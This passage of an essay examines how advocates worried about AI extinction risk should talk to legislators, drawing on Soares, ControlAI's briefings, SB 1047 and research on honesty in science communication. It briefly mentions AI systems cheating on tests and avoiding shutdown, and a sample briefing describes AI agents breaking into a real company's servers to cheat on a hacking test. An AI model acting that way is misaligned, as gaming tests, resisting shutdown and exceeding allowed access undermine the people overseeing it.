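Soares says people are good at reading social cues, so a speaker who seems ashamed of worrying about extinction teaches the listener that the worry is shameful. Speakers are taken more seriously, he says, when they treat it as a serious and widely shared concern. If a listener is dismissive, he suggests asking what they know that the Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies don't.

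Soares also argues, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, that substituting milder concerns for extinction makes listeners suspicious. Arguments about a problem the speaker considers secondary tend to look slightly off, for the same reasons the speaker considers it secondary, and the listener concludes that the speaker is confused or hiding something. The milder concerns also point officials to the wrong remedy, since a law against deepfakes does nothing about superintelligence. And there may not be time to spend many years leading officials from familiar dangers to unfamiliar ones.

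Finally, Soares argues that officials are readier to discuss the subject than advocates assume. At one dinner, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest remark any of them made was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries. He feared that AI systems would improve themselves, become superintelligent and wipe out humanity, and thought this could start in as little as three years. Soares suspects that advocates often mistake their own discomfort about saying something radical for evidence that listeners would react badly.

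Soares uses "courage" to mean saying plainly what one believes, rather than speaking forcefully, and he accepts that arrogance can annoy people and cause a backlash. He would be happy with an advocate who gives a senator their "best understanding of the evidence", says the senator doesn't have to agree, and offers to work together on other things in the meantime. His test is whether the speaker has named the main problem and said how bad they think it is. Someone who privately thinks the danger is substantial but says "in some unlikely but extreme cases" fails it. Soares even distrusts the word "risk", remarking that a passenger who sees the car heading for a cliff doesn't suggest a talk about gravity risks.

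His position therefore doesn't require unqualified messages. An advocate who says "I think there's a one-in-four chance that this kills everyone" passes the test, provided they believe that estimate.

### Dinners, endorsements and the reception of the book

Soares can't share much about the dinners because they were private. Officials who agree to have dinner with people worried about AI are probably more interested than most officials. Soares's critics have also told him that these officials may only be saying what they think their supporters want to hear.

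Soares puts more weight on the responses of advance readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. Soares had expected a much weaker response.

He says that few of the celebrities he and Yudkowsky emailed without an introduction replied. Most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, though some praised the book privately. People the two men reached through a distant personal connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, were far more willing. They tried to keep a table of their attempts, but it "quickly devolved into chaos", so nobody can work out an overall rate.

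The endorsements, which Soares reproduces, express quite different opinions. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House adviser, called the book a compelling case that superhuman AI would "almost certainly" annihilate humanity. Suzanne Spaulding, formerly of the Department of Homeland Security, wrote only that the issue is incredibly serious and demands attention. R.P. Eddy, formerly of the National Security Council, called the book a warning but added that he would "keep betting on humanity". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who gave the qualified statement, doubted that AI would lead to extinction but still thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. The seven replies are decent evidence that experienced officials will engage with a blunt warning, but weaker evidence that it convinces them. These readers also had a whole book of reasons available, which nobody can present in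 a short meeting.

When Soares wrote his essay, none of the members of Congress who had privately praised the book would endorse it publicly. This matters a lot for an advocate who wants a law, because legislators vote in public.

The book was published in September 2025 and became a New York Times bestseller. The Guardian's reviewer took its argument seriously, while reviewers in New Scientist and The Atlantic rejected it. Some sympathetic readers objected to the title. One, who had preordered the book, commented under MIRI's essay that they agreed people should be honest about their beliefs but didn't think the title was true. The title got attention, but nobody can tell how the book would have done under a milder one.

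### Are officials readier now, and why?

A page on the book's website, *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, collects statements by American politicians. One called artificial superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". Soares and Yudkowsky chose the quotations, so the list isn't evidence of how common such views are, and several of the politicians were only reporting what experts fear. One politician made a thoroughly qualified statement that used disagreement among experts as a reason to act. The politician noted that some experts expect human-level AI in a few years and others in decades, if ever, and concluded that the future was too important to leave to chance.

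Legislators also raise the subject unprompted. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, an article published by the office of Rep. Dave Min (2026), describes a roundtable that a U.S. House subcommittee held in April 2026. Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, asked whether the people building AI might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, answered that he didn't think AI would kill us, but that the government should still seriously fund AI safety research. Other members asked about government data in chatbots, pornographic fakes, energy use, and how their districts could attract AI firms.

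This supports Soares's claim that officials are ready to talk about AI risk, but not necessarily his explanation. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of MIRI's essay thinks Washington has become more receptive almost entirely because AI has become more capable. At the roundtable, for example, many members were anxious about a new Anthropic model's reported ability to hack banks and government agencies. Soares replies that congressional staff already surprised him with their interest in the summer of 2023, and that the dinner took place in late 2024. He thinks stories of AI systems cheating or avoiding shutdown have influenced officials at least as much as gains in capability, and that blunt advocates deserve credit for bringing those stories to Congress. Both explanations may be partly right, but advocates should act differently depending on which matters more. If officials are mainly responding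 to events, an advocate can wait for a good example before pushing hard.

### Replies from other people who worry about AI

Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, shares Soares's concern and agrees that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed of it, but he objects to presenting a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't find it so. Listeners then wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they are stupid, and they no longer feel free to ask why anyone would believe such a thing. Shlegeris prefers to signal through his wording and tone which claims are easier to accept. For example, he treats "AI is a huge deal" as an easier claim than "the AI might want to take our stuff".

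Soares answered that he didn't want anyone to fake certainty, and he seems to have accepted the criticism. MIRI's essay originally recommended sharing concerns "as if they're obvious and sensible". The current version advises speakers to remember how sensible and widely supported the main points are, which is advice about their own state of mind.

Another commenter agreed with Soares about directness but rejected his conclusion about AI. The commenter argued that people who don't believe everyone will die can say just as directly that there is a realistic way for AI to cause an existential catastrophe and that society should do more about it. Someone can make a modest claim firmly and without embarrassment, for example by telling a civil servant, "I think the chance is about 5%, and I think that's unacceptable." This fits Gaertig and Simmons's finding that advisers don't lose respect by giving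 a probability.

A third commenter warned against presenting a modest estimate as a very unlikely event that people should care about because the consequences would be enormous. People constantly hear arguments of this kind, the commenter said, and learn to ignore them. Soares agrees and thinks that advocates who fall back on this argument do a lot of damage. But he overstated his case when he added that hardly anyone who has studied the subject thinks the chance is really small. Other commenters pointed to informed sceptics who put it at about 1% or lower.

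Soares wants advocates to set aside whether the risk is 25% or 90% and say that the race to superintelligence should stop. The hardest objection for him concerns the step from danger to policy. A commenter who holds the lower estimate replied that at 25% there are many possible futures in which a movement to stop AI makes things much worse. The commenter compared such a movement to leftists in Iran who confidently argued that the Shah's regime had to end without knowing what would replace it. On this view, "this should stop" isn't a safe common message, and an honest speaker has to specify what kind of stop they want. The exact probability may not matter for a modest request such as independent testing, which makes sense at 5% as well as at 90%, but it matters more for a worldwide ban.

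In Soares's examples, the statements he approves of are mostly in the first person, such as "I don't think humanity should be doing it", while those he dislikes tend to press the listener to agree, as in "we can all agree". First-person claims let a legislator disagree without ending the conversation.

### Two readings of SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was the first big legislative test of these ideas. The bill applied to AI models that cost over $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to adopt safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and it would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. Soares describes it as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports, which understates its requirements. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

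SB 1047 came about partly because an advocate approached a state senator directly. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account based largely on anonymous supporters, describes how she worked out her pitch in the car on the way to his office. Months later she learned that he had taken it seriously and was looking for ways to help.

While supporters were drafting the bill, Soares advised them to be much more explicit about extinction and to include stronger rules. One of the drafters, a friend of his, thinks the veto proved Soares wrong, because the bill was already slightly too controversial and a weaker one might have become law. Soares thinks it failed partly because it was too mild to make sense. He cites Ted Cruz, who saw AI regulation as a handicap in a race with China, and JD Vance, who saw it as a way for large companies to keep out competitors. Soares thinks both saw it as red tape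 for an ordinary industry. He asks why the bill's supporters would request annual reports if they really expected everyone to die.

A single veto can't settle whether the bill failed because it was too mild or too bold, as Soares admits. Suppose Newsom had a 70% chance of vetoing such a bill if mildness was the problem, and a 60% chance if boldness was. His veto would then favour the first explanation only very slightly. A decisive comparison would need a second bill that differed only in how openly it discussed extinction.

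There are reasons to doubt Soares's reading. His critic in the LessWrong discussion couldn't see which opponents would have supported a stronger bill, since AI companies and investors led the opposition. Another commenter argued that legislators judge a bill by its likely effects, including unintended ones, and care little about what motivated it. Some opponents also understood that the bill was about extreme dangers, the message Soares thinks wasn't getting through, and objected for that reason. Zoe Lofgren, a senior California Democrat in Congress, complained that it concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored harms that people could already demonstrate.

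Soares's fallback argument is that a bill can improve the debate even if it fails. He recalls saying at the time that a more explicit bill would be less likely to pass but better for the debate, though he concedes that this may be hindsight. He thinks the actual bill led people to believe that annual reports were an adequate answer to the danger.

His friend's view gained some support a year later, when Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. It required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. But in the year between the two bills, AI had advanced and experts Newsom had appointed had issued a report, so this comparison is confounded too. Anyone who wants to prevent superintelligence would also object that a law can pass without solving the problem.

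### ControlAI's briefings

García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* gives the most detailed account of briefings for legislators. As a policy adviser at ControlAI, she briefed over 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, usually with a colleague. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Many of the meetings resulted from unsolicited emails.

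She found that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly because they used ChatGPT for simple jobs such as drafting a speech. One staff member told her that it was "only good for chicken recipes", and that even those were not very good. An MP typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, so hardly any office can research AI. Several people said that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that hearing about the risks was refreshing.

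One in three of the parliamentarians publicly supported ControlAI's campaign, acknowledging the concern that AI poses an extinction risk and calling for targeted regulation of the most advanced systems. People had told ControlAI at the start that legislators would never back such strong wording. García Martínez uses public support as a measure because parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time.

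García Martínez contrasts two ways to open the conversation. If she says "AI poses an extinction risk", the parliamentarian asks how, and she has to prove an extraordinary claim as a stranger with no special authority. Instead, she can read out the Statement on AI Risk and hand over the list of people who signed it. The parliamentarian notices Nobel laureates and the heads of the leading AI companies, and sometimes remarks that even Bill Gates is there. She then admits that the names surprised her too, and explains what worries these people to a parliamentarian who now has a reason to listen.

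The second opening is also easier to defend, because anyone can check who signed the statement. But like any list of signatories, it can make experts seem more united than they are. It also won't suit every audience, because warnings from company heads didn't persuade the conservatives in Engagious's focus groups. When parliamentarians suspect the companies of hype, García Martínez points to warnings from scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and from employees who were willing to give up valuable shares.

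Soares uses the same authority to challenge listeners, asking what they know that Nobel laureates don't. García Martínez's style is gentler. When one parliamentarian assured her team that a company's board would stop any unacceptably risky system, she advised asking whether boards always prevent harm. Neither she nor Soares has tested which style works better.

She also considers what happens after the meeting, when parliamentarians who support a campaign must be able to explain why in their own words. A dense technical case can persuade them on the day but be no help with that later. She recommends lines such as "AI is grown, not built", meaning that engineers train an AI system on data rather than write its abilities line by line, and understand little of how the result works. The line simplifies a great deal, but it needs no probability because it makes no prediction.

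ControlAI's later results look stronger. Andrea Miotti (2026), the group's founder, reported that about half of the British legislators it briefs now support the campaign, that over 110 have supported it, and that the House of Lords has held two debates on superintelligence and extinction. By March 2026 the group had briefed 279 legislators across several countries and over 90 US congressional offices. On its page about its American work, ControlAI reports more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025 and over 195,000 messages from constituents, but it gives no rate of support, so its American and British results can't be compared.

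The British totals are not quite consistent. More than 100 of the 279 legislators were in Canada and Germany, which leaves fewer than 180 in Britain. If half of those had signed, there would be fewer than 90 supporters, not 110. Some supporters may have signed without a briefing, or "one in two" may be approximate.

### What a comparison pitch would add

ControlAI's record refutes the prediction that no legislator would sign a statement mentioning extinction. But every parliamentarian heard some version of the same pitch, so the record doesn't show that talking about extinction works better than talking about something else. ControlAI's one in three would be the worse result if a briefing on AI-assisted bioweapons, with an equally demanding request, had persuaded 45% of them, but it would be good evidence for Soares's view if that briefing had persuaded only 15%.

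The parliamentarians also chose to accept the meeting. Those who ignored several emails may have been less open to the subject, so one in three of those briefed could be a much smaller share of everyone ControlAI approached. Signing a statement also commits a legislator to little. ControlAI now wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and a parliamentarian who acknowledged a concern in 2025 hasn't agreed to that.

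The rise from one in three to one in two also doesn't show that the pitch improved. It may well have, since García Martínez keeps about 80% of it constant and experiments with the rest. But AI was constantly in the news, and each new supporter made signing safer for the next, since a parliamentarian takes less of a risk by joining 100 colleagues on a list than by joining five.

ControlAI could learn more by randomly choosing which of the two openings to use before each meeting. With 70 parliamentarians, 35 would hear each version, and a difference between 12 supporters and 18 could easily be due to chance. With 280, the same rates would give about 48 and 72 supporters, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. The group now holds enough meetings to run this test.

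### How policymakers use uncertain evidence

The experiments with officials described below concerned ordinary policy questions, not AI. In the most encouraging study, *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy studies, changed their beliefs after hearing them, and valued larger studies more. In a separate experiment, the researchers told mayors about evidence that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes, which made municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt such letters.

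A reminder letter is cheap, the mayor can send it without anyone's permission, and the benefit arrives soon. An AI safety law has none of these advantages. Still, the result suggests that officials act on evidence when it comes with a specific action they have the power to take, and an advocate can at least present evidence that way.

Officials seem to be worse at taking a study's uncertainty into account. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, gave policymakers, aid practitioners and researchers new results about development programmes. People changed their minds more after good news than after bad. A result with a wide range around it should also change an opinion less than one with a narrow range, but often the width didn't make enough difference.

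If this carries over to AI, an official who hears "between 2% and 30%" may remember one number and forget how unsure the speaker was. Given the preference for good news, that number may be the reassuring end of the range. The advocate can guard against this by saying what the range means for the decision: "Even if the true figure is 2%, I'd want independent tests before release."

Scale is hard to convey. Toma and Bell (2024), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked officials in US government agencies to judge the value of programmes. Their judgements changed surprisingly little when a programme achieved much more. They became more sensitive to impact when they saw two programmes side by side, or saw the cost as an annual amount per person helped. For an AI warning, this suggests comparing the risk with one the official already regulates, such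 as accidents at nuclear power stations, instead of repeating how many people would die.

The economist Charles Manski has long criticised "incredible certitude", his term for exact predictions that the evidence can't support. One of his examples is the Congressional Budget Office's 2010 estimate that Barack Obama's health care reform would reduce federal deficits by roughly $140 billion over ten years. The office gave no range, although nobody could know how patients, employers and insurers would respond. Manski thinks that policymakers who see the real uncertainty can choose policies that would work under several outcomes, or try several policies and learn from the results.

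He also describes "dueling certitudes", in which experts make contradictory predictions with equal confidence. A legislator faces this when one witness says superintelligence will kill everyone and another says that is nonsense. Neither gives the legislator a way to weigh the two claims, so the legislator may decide by party loyalty or personal liking.

Officials often ask for certainty. Manski repeats a story, possibly invented, in which an economist offers President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range and Johnson replies, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." An advocate can tell such an official "One in ten is my best guess," which gives a single number without pretending to be certain.

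A legislator can drop an expert's qualification even while the expert is still testifying. At a US Senate hearing in July 2023, Yoshua Bengio said that human-level AI might arrive within a few years or within decades. Senator Richard Blumenthal later told the witnesses that they all seemed to agree it was perhaps only a couple of years away. Blumenthal was attentive and sympathetic, but he had kept only the shorter estimate. Bengio corrected him, repeating that there was a lot of uncertainty and that it could still take a couple of decades, but most experts don't get the chance to correct a legislator on the spot.

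### Officials who turn the warnings against regulation

In August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, wrote on X that the "doomer narratives were wrong". He said doomers had predicted that the leading AI model would improve itself, leave its competitors behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, several companies had models of similar ability. Two months later, he accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulations that would suit it.

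Sacks treated a forecast as failed before it was due. *AI 2027* placed the takeoff in 2027, and many people who worry about extinction never predicted a rapid takeoff. But few officials will check who predicted what. Advocates can answer Sacks more easily if they can point to their own forecast with a date and a probability than if they have said only that superintelligence is imminent and will kill everyone.

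Other officials have objected to the kind of evidence behind the warnings. In his veto message on SB 1047, Newsom asked for rules based on an empirical analysis of what AI systems can do. A commenter on *Sad times for AI safety*, a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, considered this Newsom's best reason for the veto and thought it wrong to restrict freedom of expression on the basis of thought experiments. Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

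More careful warnings might not have changed any of these minds. Sacks and Vance disliked regulation for other reasons, including competition with China, and would probably have found another argument against it. The damage is more likely among undecided colleagues who hear that the doomers were wrong and have no reply. Nobody has measured how many legislators are in that position.

### A two-minute briefing

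Before meeting an official, an advocate should settle on one number and use it everywhere. *The Problem* quotes two estimates by Hinton. He said that if he were advising governments, he would give a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years. In April 2024 he said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%. He may have been allowing for colleagues who are less worried, which would be a good reason. But a legislator who finds both figures will wonder which to believe, so the gap needs a sentence of explanation.

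The briefing below is for a legislator in a country with no law on testing before release. The amendment and the date are invented.

> In July 2026, about 700 AI agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into a real company's servers, apparently to cheat on the test. Nobody had told them to, and the damage was limited. I'm worried that when systems like these are far more capable than we are, we could lose control of them for good, and that this could kill everyone. My best guess is a one-in-ten chance in the next twenty years if governments do nothing. That's a judgement, and I could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Here is a 2023 warning about extinction from AI, with the names of the people who signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest prize with them, thinks the risk is practically zero, so the experts disagree. You don't have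 to decide who's right. We don't let people fly in a new plane just because the manufacturer thinks it's probably safe, but a company can release the most powerful AI in the world here without showing anyone else that it's safe. Would you sign this amendment before the vote on the 14th? Independent testers would examine the most powerful systems before release, and the regulator could delay any that fail. I'd want that even if the risk were one in a hundred. If the tests keep finding nothing, I'll come back and tell you I was too worried.

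The advocate should leave the legislator with the text of the amendment and a short article by someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated. The legislator will hear that argument from opponents anyway and is better off reading it before the debate.

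## Which simplifications are ethically defensible

In an October 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine, the American climate scientist Stephen Schneider described a conflict between telling the public everything and getting the public to listen. He said that as a scientist he had promised to tell the whole truth, including "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts", but that he also wanted, as a human being, to reduce the risk of a disaster, which required public support and plenty of media coverage. To get that coverage, he said, scientists had to "offer up scary scenarios", simplify, and say little about their doubts. Schneider called this a "double ethical bind". He said each scientist has to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both."

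Critics usually quoted the passage without that last sentence, which made it look like a confession. ClimateSight's *The Schneider Quote* (2009) mentions a hostile editorial in a Detroit newspaper. In March 1996, the economist Julian Simon went further, quoting Schneider in the American Physical Society's newsletter as saying that scientists "should consider stretching the truth", which Schneider had never said. Simon told the editor about the error only after the issue had gone to print. Schneider replied in the same newsletter with the full passage and explained that he had been criticising the media's demand for soundbites, not recommending exaggeration.

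The full passage clears him of advocating lies, but balancing honesty against effectiveness still seems to allow scientists to give up some honesty. Curry (2014), a climatologist who often criticises her own field, published a commentary that takes this view. It concedes that the remark may on some level be an admission of fraud, but also calls it a statement of great candour.

In his 1996 reply, Schneider suggests two ways to be both effective and honest. The first is to find metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. For AI, an advocate might say, "We're about to drive over a bridge, and half the engineers we asked think there's at least a one-in-ten chance that it will fall." This metaphor overstates how well AI researchers can judge the risk, since they can't inspect superintelligence the way engineers inspect a bridge. Schneider's second suggestion is to write at several lengths,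 from editorials to books, so that anyone who wants the caveats can find them.

He also urged scientists to separate the scientific questions of what can happen and how likely it is from the question of what to do about it, which depends on values. He said that when they give a probability, they should say whether it is objective or subjective and what it is based on. An advocate who follows this advice might say, "One in ten is my own guess. I think that's far too high, but how much risk to accept is a question for all of us."

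This advice eases the bind but doesn't remove it. A short video may have room for only one sentence about the danger, and most viewers will never open the book, so the speaker still has to decide what that sentence can leave out.

### What speakers owe their audience

Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer (2014), in *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty*, offer five principles for scientists who address policymakers and the public: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, openness about process, and a statement of how uncertain the conclusions are. They regard some of these as important in themselves and others only as means to an end, which speakers can trade against one another. For example, an advocate can easily give up a little precision by saying "about half" instead of "51%", which makes the sentence easier to remember. "AI researchers agree" is even easier to remember,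 but it's false.

In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), the philosopher Stephen John denies that scientists have any basic duty to be sincere, open or honest. He argues that non-experts rarely judge the evidence themselves. They assume that scientific institutions work well enough for scientists to assert only what meets scientific standards, and that claims meeting those standards deserve belief.

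*Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* (Figdor, 2023) describes the conclusions John draws. A creationist who teaches evolution well is insincere, but she is right to say what she says. Openness can also backfire, because many people have an unrealistic picture of how science works. In 2009, for example, someone published private emails in which climate researchers discussed using a "trick" to "hide the decline". Many readers wrongly thought the emails showed fraud.

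John argues against honesty with the example of a shepherd who sees one wolf but shouts that a pack is attacking, because the villagers wouldn't come for a single wolf. They end up with a false belief about the number of wolves but a true belief that the sheep are in danger. John calls this "well-leading", the benevolent counterpart of misleading.

John's argument does not clearly justify someone who puts the risk at 10% and says "AI will kill everyone". John also says that scientists shouldn't engage in "wishful speaking", which means making claims for their effects when the claims aren't well established. The shepherd has seen a wolf, whereas nobody has established that superintelligence would kill everyone. John's argument also needs institutions that filter what their members say. In *To better enable others to avoid being misled when trying to learn*, O'Rourke (2018) doubts that even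 statistics has such institutions, because statisticians' choice of methods is largely idiosyncratic. Extinction forecasting has no standard method, so a listener can't assume that a confident forecast has passed any test.

In *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, Moore (2018) argues that well-leading also works only if the audience already trusts the speaker and doesn't know what the speaker is doing. Moore compares it to the attitude of American doctors in 1961, when a survey suggested that 90% of those who diagnosed cancer would choose not to tell the patient. He also quotes the economist Dani Rodrik, who says that his colleagues debate the drawbacks of free trade among themselves but hide their doubts in public to avoid giving "ammunition to the barbarians". People who warn about AI are in a worse position than those doctors or economists were, because many people already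 suspect their motives.

Figdor thinks John's position is inconsistent. John condemns wishful speaking because it treats the audience's beliefs as tools, but the shepherd treats the villagers' beliefs the same way. John could answer that the shepherd at least gives the villagers a true belief about what matters most to them. But this defence works only if the speaker knows that belief is true.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust, which an audience gives, from trustworthiness, which a speaker has or lacks. In her 2002 BBC lectures, she argued that disclosing more information does little to restore trust if people keep deceiving one another. Moore quotes her remark that plants don't flourish when we pull them up too often to check their roots. On her view, advocates don't need to publish every internal email, but they mustn't deceive people.

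O'Neill's distinction also matters when measuring the effect of a warning. *Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness about good news raises trust and openness about bad news lowers it, so a dishonest speaker could gain trust by hiding the bad news. Finding that people trust a message more when it leaves out the sceptics therefore doesn't justify leaving them out, because it only shows an advocate how to seem trustworthy.

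Few listeners will check an advocate's reasoning, but Moore points out that people rarely judge experts on their own. They rely on what he calls trust proxies, such as journalists, elected representatives and campaign groups. ACT UP, an AIDS activist group, learned enough about clinical trials to act as a proxy for many people affected by the disease. A warning can therefore be short for most of its audience, as long as the full argument is available to the few people who will check it on their behalf.

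### Are warnings allowed more exaggeration than reassurances?

Peter Sandman, who has advised activists, companies and governments on disputes about risk since the 1970s, thinks the public tolerates exaggeration from people who warn about a risk but resents it from people who offer reassurance. In his experience, both sides rarely lie outright but often tell half-truths, and each believes that its own half-truths lead people towards the truth.

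Sandman gives two reasons why this may be fair. A smoke alarm that misses a fire is far worse than one that goes off without a fire, so it makes sense to set alarms to go off too often. Companies also have more power than their critics, and people expect more care from the powerful.

He describes what audiences tolerate and doesn't advise anyone to exploit it. He says exaggerated warnings still erode a source's credibility, more so for officials than for activists. He also thinks exaggerating one's certainty does more damage than exaggerating how bad the outcome would be. If he's right, an advocate should worry more about the "will" in "AI will kill everyone" than about the "everyone". This is a consultant's judgement, not an experimental result, though it fits the studies of confident witnesses.

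The smoke alarm comparison justifies warning people about a disaster that has only a one in ten chance of happening, but not telling them that it is certain. Someone who smells smoke can wake the neighbours without claiming to have seen flames. False alarms about AI could also do far more harm than disturbing people's sleep, for example if they led governments to block useful medical systems. Sandman's *Precaution Advocacy Index* includes a criticism of health warnings that overstate the dangers of vaping, because frightened smokers may decide to keep smoking.

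The heads of AI companies warn the public about AI risk, but they also run the powerful businesses that the public expects to be careful. Audiences may therefore forgive an exaggeration from a small campaign group but resent the same words from Sam Altman.

### Lying, misleading, omitting and softening

Suppose an advocate believes there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within twenty years if governments do nothing. The advocate could depart from this belief in several ways:

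- Lying means asserting something one believes to be false so that others will believe it. For example, "I'm certain that AI will kill everyone."
- Misleading with a true statement means choosing a fact that leads the listener to a false conclusion. For example, "Some AI researchers put the chance of extinction at 100%." A few people did give that answer in AI Impacts' survey, but a listener may think it is common.
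- Omission means leaving something out. For example, "I think there's a one-in-ten chance that AI will kill everyone", without the twenty years or the condition.
- Softening would be "I'm here because I'm worried about jobs", from an advocate who came to talk about extinction.

People who have been misled seldom see it as less serious than being lied to, though some people think it is, since the listener draws the false conclusion. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, its operator announced that the plant was "cooling according to design". The company's public relations director later explained to Sandman that engineers design such plants to cool even after serious mistakes. The statement was literally true, but Sandman says it irreparably damaged the company's credibility.

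No speaker can say everything, but an omission becomes misleading when the missing information would change what the listener believes or does. In a warning about AI risk, leaving out the condition under which the harm would occur matters more than leaving out the date.

Softening is the hardest simplification to judge. An advocate who worries about job losses but fears extinction more can honestly talk to a trade union about jobs, but would be lying if they told a legislator that job losses were their greatest fear. Many cases fall between these two. Sandman observes that animal rights activists usually appeal in public to animal welfare, because more people accept it. Their listeners learn of a real concern but may not realise how much further the activists want to go. Similarly, someone who joins a campaign against a data centre because of its water use might feel cheated if they learn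 that the organisers' real aim is a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Softening can be dishonest even when it works, which is a separate problem from Soares's objection that it fails.

Softening a warning can misrepresent an advocate's belief as much as exaggerating it does. In a hypothetical case, an advocate thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. If the advocate mentions extinction only as "an extreme scenario", a listener might put the chance at 0.1%, a hundred times lower than the advocate's estimate. Saying "AI will kill everyone" overstates that estimate by a factor of ten. Real listeners will vary, but a cautious tone doesn't guarantee an accurate impression.

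A well-known example from climate science is the IPCC's 2007 projection that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The figures excluded future rapid changes in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists couldn't yet model them well. The report stated the exclusion, but anyone who heard only the numbers would have missed it. Keohane and colleagues think the incomplete figures may have led some audiences to underestimate the danger.

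Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction*, argue that this is part of a wider pattern. They found that climate scientists, though often accused of alarmism, had tended to underestimate several effects of warming. They suggest that researchers associate good science with restraint, and so lean towards the less dramatic answer. AI researchers may do the same when they talk to officials, although they have no measurement comparable to sea level that would later show whether they were too cautious.

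### Do the stakes justify exaggeration?

Some people might accept all this and still think that a danger as great as extinction overrides the usual duty to be honest. A simple calculation makes the case look strong. Suppose the risk is 10%, a treaty would halve it, and exaggerating would raise the chance of a treaty by one percentage point. With about eight billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is:

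0.01 × 0.05 × 8,000,000,000 = 4,000,000

Few people would let four million others die to avoid telling a lie. There are three main objections to the argument, and each has a serious reply.

One objection is that the argument assumes a certainty nobody has. Experts disagree about whether the danger exists, so a speaker who exaggerates because "everyone will die otherwise" treats a disputed claim as settled. The best reply is that the calculation doesn't require certainty, since even a 1% risk gives 400,000 expected lives saved. This is correct about extinction, but the speaker must also be confident that exaggerating helps. If it instead lowers the chance of a treaty by one percentage point, the original calculation gives four million expected deaths. There is too little evidence on how unqualified claims affect belief, trust and action for anyone to be sure whether exaggerating helps or harms.

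The same calculation can also justify hiding the risk. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose the head of an AI company believes that superintelligence would prevent half of these deaths, and that hiding its dangers would raise by one percentage point the chance of getting it a year earlier. Lying would then save 300,000 lives in expectation. An advocate who accepts the emergency argument can't object to this lie in principle, but can only dispute the company head's numbers.

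Another objection is that exaggeration takes the decision away from the audience. Some people would reject a one-in-ten chance of extinction whatever the benefits, while others, such as someone with an incurable disease, might accept it for faster medical progress. A speaker who says extinction "will" happen makes that choice for them. John's later work describes a similar wrong. According to an abstract by Bennett Holman on the philosophy index PhilArchive, John thinks wishful speaking is wrong because the speaker secretly relies on values the hearer doesn't accept.

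The best reply is that an exaggeration can help people do what they would have chosen anyway. The villagers want to save their sheep, and will probably thank the shepherd afterwards. In *Educational Falsehoods*, Lepoutre (2025) defends the related view that falsehoods can be indispensable for educating the public about urgent scientific matters when circumstances are far from ideal. He argues that the charge of deception helps to show when this practice is permissible, but doesn't rule it out.

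This reply is somewhat persuasive for simplifications that teach people something. "AI is grown, not built" isn't literally true, but it gives most listeners a better idea of how engineers make these systems. When someone who puts the chance at 10% says "AI will kill everyone", listeners come away with a worse idea of the risk they have to decide about. The villagers also agree about what they want and can count the wolves when they arrive, whereas people disagree about how much risk to accept from AI and may have to decide long before anyone can check the forecast.

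The remaining objection is that exaggeration damages other people's credibility as well as the exaggerator's. If the public comes to think of AI safety researchers as alarmists, a careful researcher who later discovers a specific danger will find it harder to be taken seriously. Defenders of exaggeration can reply that preserving credibility is pointless if everyone dies before it can help. They can also point out that nobody has measured how much one AI advocate damages another's credibility.

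That reply holds only if there is very little time. If superintelligence arrives in two years, there may be no later warning to protect, but if it takes fifteen, the most important warning may come from a scientist in year twelve who has better evidence. An advocate who isn't sure of the timing has a reason to protect the credibility of other speakers, who never agreed to risk it. Without measurements, neither side can show how much damage exaggeration does, so the exaggerator can't show that the damage is small.

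None of these objections rules out every lie in an emergency. Most people would forgive a short lie if it would certainly prevent a catastrophe and nothing else would. But public warnings about AI are part of a long argument, and an advocate can always state the odds honestly instead.

### Distress, fatalism and violence

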